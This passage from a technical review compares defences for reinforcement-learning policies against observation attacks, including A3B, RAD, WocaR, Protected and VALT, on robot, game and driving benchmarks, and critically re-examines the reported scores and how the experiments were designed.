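| Protected, with adaptation | 3,652 / 2,221 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 4,720 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,680 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,228 / 4,312 |

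On Hopper, the gradient attack cut PPO's score from 4,128 to 128. Under the same attack, WocaR scored 2,647, RAD 3,110 and A3B 3,465. A3B beat RADIAL, WocaR and RAD on every robot under both of these attacks and under a second one-step attack.

The other tests mostly support the same conclusion. In one highway simulator, A3B scored 22.6 under the gradient attack, RAD 20.0 and undefended PPO 15.2. WocaR scored 6.2, worse than no defence, but it may have been badly tuned for the task. A2B, A3B and RADIAL all reached the maximum score of 21 in Pong under the gradient attack, so that test cannot rank them.

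### A good algorithm or a good criterion?

These results are better evidence for A3B than for the idea of minimizing the loss from an attack. A2B has the same objective as A3B, but it beat WocaR by only 42 to 245 points against the long-horizon attacker. RAD, which also penalizes the loss, stayed within 85 points of WocaR in that test. On Walker2d, replacing A2B's estimate of the true state with A3B's added 934 points, nine times A2B's lead over WocaR.

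A3B doesn't always lose the fewest points either. On HalfCheetah, the long-horizon attacker lowered A3B's score by 1,060 points and RAD's by 193. A3B still scored higher under attack because its score was higher to begin with.

Belaire and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty, on HalfCheetah:

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without attack | 5,620 | 5,538 | 4,994 | 4,286 |
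| Score under a one-step attack | 4,897 | 4,986 | 4,731 | 4,021 |
| Loss | 723 | 552 | 263 | 265 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the loss by almost two thirds, but the policy became worse both with and without the attack. If training maximized $(1-\lambda)V+\lambda U$ exactly, a larger $\lambda$ could never lower $U$, the value under attack. The drop in $U$ from 4,986 to 4,021 therefore suggests that the surrogate, the optimizer or the assumed attacker made training depart substantially from the exact objective. The results also show that a policy can reduce its loss by doing worse when nobody attacks.

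### The rival that adapts

Protected, which Xiangyu Liu and colleagues published in 2024, trains a set of policies, each with its own strengths. After deployment, it adjusts how often it uses each policy based on the result of each complete run. Against the long-horizon attacker, it scored higher than A3B on Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, and nearly the same on HalfCheetah.

Belaire and colleagues say that their methods beat both versions of Protected in every one-step test except those on Ant, but their table contains another exception. Under the second one-step attack on Walker2d, Protected scored 5,148 and A3B 5,025, although Protected's results varied so much that the difference means little. On Ant, Protected beat A3B under the same attack by 4,264 to 4,071, even without adapting.

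The paper prints the results for the adapting version of Protected in grey and leaves them out when marking the best scores. Its reason is that Protected may need up to 800 complete runs against an attacker, and a self-driving car can't safely learn by crashing. The paper therefore treats the version without adaptation as the fair comparison, and A3B beats that version on all four robots against the long-horizon attacker.

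This is a good reason not to use Protected in a car, but it doesn't apply where a failed run does little harm, as in a game or many recommendation systems. Switching off adaptation also removes the part of the method that chooses among its policies. And Protected may need far fewer than 800 runs. After ten, it scored 3,221 on Hopper, 5,520 on Walker2d, 4,522 on HalfCheetah and 4,186 on Ant against the long-horizon attacker. All four scores are above A3B's, though the lead on HalfCheetah is only 44 points.

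However, the test favoured Protected because Protected adapted to an attacker that stayed the same from run to run, while a real attacker could change tactics too. Protected also has several policies, so Belaire and colleagues had to attack it with a different procedure, which may have been weaker.

### How often attacks succeed and how much they cost

The earlier paper by Belaire and colleagues shows why counting successful attacks is not enough. In a highway simulator, an attacker chose a few moments to alter the policy's observations. The researchers recorded the final score and how often the attack changed the policy's action. All the methods scored about 22 without an attack. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that the attempts are counts per run.

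| Method | Attempts | Share that changed the action | Score | Changed actions per run | Points lost per changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 | 59 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 0.7 | 21 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 5 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 0.7 | 6 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

RADIAL kept its original action in 95% of the attack attempts but still lost most of its score, while RAD-CHT changed its action in 60% of them and lost only about 2 points. A policy can avoid situations where a single mistake would lose many points, like the car that leaves extra room.

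The figures for RADIAL can't be quite right as they stand. A run scores only about 22 points, so one changed action can't lower the score by 59 unless some scores are far below zero. With 0.3 changed actions per run, at least 70% of runs would have none, so the average score should be at least 15. The attempts may come from a few selected runs. The comparison between WocaR and RAD-CHT doesn't have this problem and supports the same distinction.

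The table also mixes training methods. For tasks like this one, the versions of RADIAL and WocaR tested were based on a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a Q-function with a neural network. RAD-DRN is the version of RAD closest to these, and its score of 9.9 is a much smaller improvement than RAD-PPO's 18. Both versions of RAD minimize the same surrogate, so most of RAD-PPO's advantage over WocaR may come from PPO.

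### Scores that appear in both papers

The attacked scores of RADIAL, WocaR and RAD on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are identical to the last digit in both papers, so the two papers are not independent tests of these older methods. Yet the earlier paper gives the size of the gradient attack as 5/255, or about 0.02, and the later one gives 0.1. If the older methods' scores come from the smaller attack and A3B's come from the larger one, the comparison understates A3B's lead. If A3B's scores also come from the smaller attack, the later paper misstates the attack size.

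The later paper also contains at least one copying error. It gives PPO's score on HalfCheetah under the gradient attack as −27 in one table and 5,620 in another. The second number is PPO's score on Ant without an attack. An error like this doesn't overturn the main pattern, but small differences between methods deserve little weight until someone repeats the tests.

### Training against the worst attacker

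Training a policy against its worst attacker usually requires a second learner to play the attacker, which about doubles the number of simulator steps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* avoids the extra learner by using the policy's own value function, with its sign reversed, to identify the observations that would do the most harm. This works because the attacker gains exactly what the policy loses. Its method, VALT, trains the policy against an attacker that favours harmful observations but doesn't always choose the worst one.

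VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and so needs fewer simulator steps than PPO. The table shows each method's lowest average score across all the attacks tried. Each entry comes from the policy with the median result among several training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 871 | 540 | −128 | −404 |
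| PPO, stable actions | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| PPO against a learned attacker | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| SAC, no defence | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC, stable actions | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| VALT, mostly random attacker with a share of worst cases | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT, smoothly weighted attacker | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

On Hopper, SAC with no defence did better than every defended version of PPO, so the training algorithm mattered more there than the choice of defence. Worst-case training came first on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while training for stable actions came first on Walker2d and Ant. On every robot except Walker2d, VALT also included a penalty for unstable actions, so its results there don't isolate the effect of worst-case training.

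The paper did not test RAD or ACoE, and scores from different papers can't replace a direct comparison because they vary too much. Against a learned long-horizon attacker on Ant, WocaR scored 2,779 in Belaire and colleagues' paper, 896 in the VALT paper, and 1,830 in a third paper. A3B's lead over WocaR on Ant was 426 points, much less than the differences between these scores.

### Does robustness have to cost anything?

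That third paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that a robust policy need not perform worse when nobody attacks. It assumes that an attack never changes which action is truly best. In a game, for example, the best move would stay the same when an attack alters the picture. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack.

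Under this assumption, the criteria agree. The best policy takes the same action whether it sees the true state or the altered one, so it loses nothing to the attack, its actions are stable, and its worst-case value is as high as possible. The criteria can conflict only where a permitted change to the observation changes the best action. Li and colleagues argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks, but the hospital with the resistant infection is one case, because swapping "mild" and "severe" changes which drug is better.

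Li and colleagues argue that trained policies fail, even if the best ordinary policy is already robust, because the usual training objective reduces the average Bellman error and can leave large errors at inputs an attacker can find. They instead minimize an approximation of the largest error. In the game RoadRunner, a very small attack cut the score of a policy trained on the average error from 43,795 to 0, while the score of their own policy fell from 49,500 to 48,230.

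On the robots, the lowest score of their PPO version across six attacks was higher than that of each of the three defences they compared it with. Those defences included WocaR but not RAD or ACoE. Without an attack, their version scored higher than ordinary PPO on three robots and about 7% lower on Ant. But the results depend heavily on tuning. On Walker2d, the lowest score was 4,303 with the chosen setting of one parameter, but 1,098 and 1,362 with two other settings, compared with 1,064 for WocaR.

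### Damage to the values of other actions

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that training a policy for stable actions can make its Q-function wrong about the alternative actions, even while the policy keeps choosing the right one. "Counterfactuality" in the title refers to these alternatives, as in work on environment models.

To test this, Korkmaz made trained policies take either their second-ranked or their last-ranked action in a fraction of states chosen at random. If the ranking is right, the last-ranked action should do more harm. The table shows the loss averaged over fractions from 0 to 1. An average loss of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the lowest possible score at every fraction.

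| Game | Ordinary: second / last | Trained for stable actions: second / last |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 / 0.398 | 0.449 / 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 / 0.393 | 0.414 / 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 / 0.311 | 0.351 / 0.241 |

In all three games, the policies trained for stability did worse when they took their second-ranked action than when they took their lowest-ranked one. Korkmaz concludes that this training assigns random values to the actions other than the top choice. But random values would make the two actions about equally harmful, so the results suggest that the training distorts the values systematically.

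One of Korkmaz's proofs shows how this could happen. It uses a problem with two states and three actions, whose true values in one state are 1, 0.10 and 0.09. The training penalty is smaller when the gap between the best and second-best actions is wider. The worst action in this state is the best in the other, and the model uses the same parameters for both states, so raising that action's value in the other state also raises it in this one. As a result, the training loss is lower for the false values 1.10, 0.09 and 0.099 than for the true ones, even though the false values reverse the order of the two inferior actions.

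In this example, though, a small attack could not change the best action even with the true values. The penalty keeps rewarding a wider gap after the policy is already safe. If it stopped at zero once no attack could change the action, the true values would have the lowest possible loss. The proof therefore identifies a flaw in one form of penalty, not necessarily in every method for keeping actions stable.

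The closest opposing argument comes from an earlier paper by Li and colleagues. They prove that the exact solution of their robust equation is the true Q-function, which values every action correctly. Korkmaz tested the 2024 version of their method and reports the same kind of distortion as in the other methods. Both results can be right because a neural network may end up far from the exact solution.

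A wrong ranking of actions that the policy never takes does no immediate harm, but it matters if the best action becomes unavailable, for example because a patient is allergic to the preferred drug. It also matters for defences that compare Q-values at deployment, such as the worst-case rule of Venkatesh and colleagues.

Korkmaz did not test RAD or ACoE. The DQN version of ACoE uses separate networks for the value and the penalty, so the penalty does not directly distort the Q-function in the same way. The PPO version's value network does not estimate a separate value for each action, so Korkmaz's test does not apply to the robot results in the first table.

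### Separating the criterion from the algorithm

A fair test would start with one training method, such as SAC, and change only the term that makes the policy robust. One version would maximize worst-case value, another would penalize unstable actions, and a third would penalize the loss from an attack. WocaR can't serve as the first version because it also penalizes unstable actions. Each version should get the same number of tuning runs, and researchers should choose settings using attackers that don't appear in the final test.

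The test should also include a version of A3B that weights all nearby states equally. A3B's own weights are already close to equal, so if the simpler version did just as well, A3B's success would have little to do with reasoning about the attacker.

Researchers should train the final attackers against each finished policy until further training no longer lowers the policy's score. Results from a single attacker can be misleading. On Walker2d, the first version of VALT in the table scored 5,820 against one learned attacker and 3,442 against another. Researchers should also report the scores with and without an attack, and the difference between them.

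Small problems would help too, because researchers can calculate the exact best policy under each criterion and measure how far the trained policy falls short of it. The robot with two doors and a safe button would be a useful case because C-ACoE misses the entire loss there.

Every policy in these experiments learned by acting in a simulator, which is the largest gap in the evidence for offline learning. A direct test would train all three versions on the same fixed log with the same fitted reward model, and vary how often the log contains the mistakes an attacker could cause. RORL already provides the version with stable actions, so researchers would need to add the other two penalties to the same pessimistic learner.
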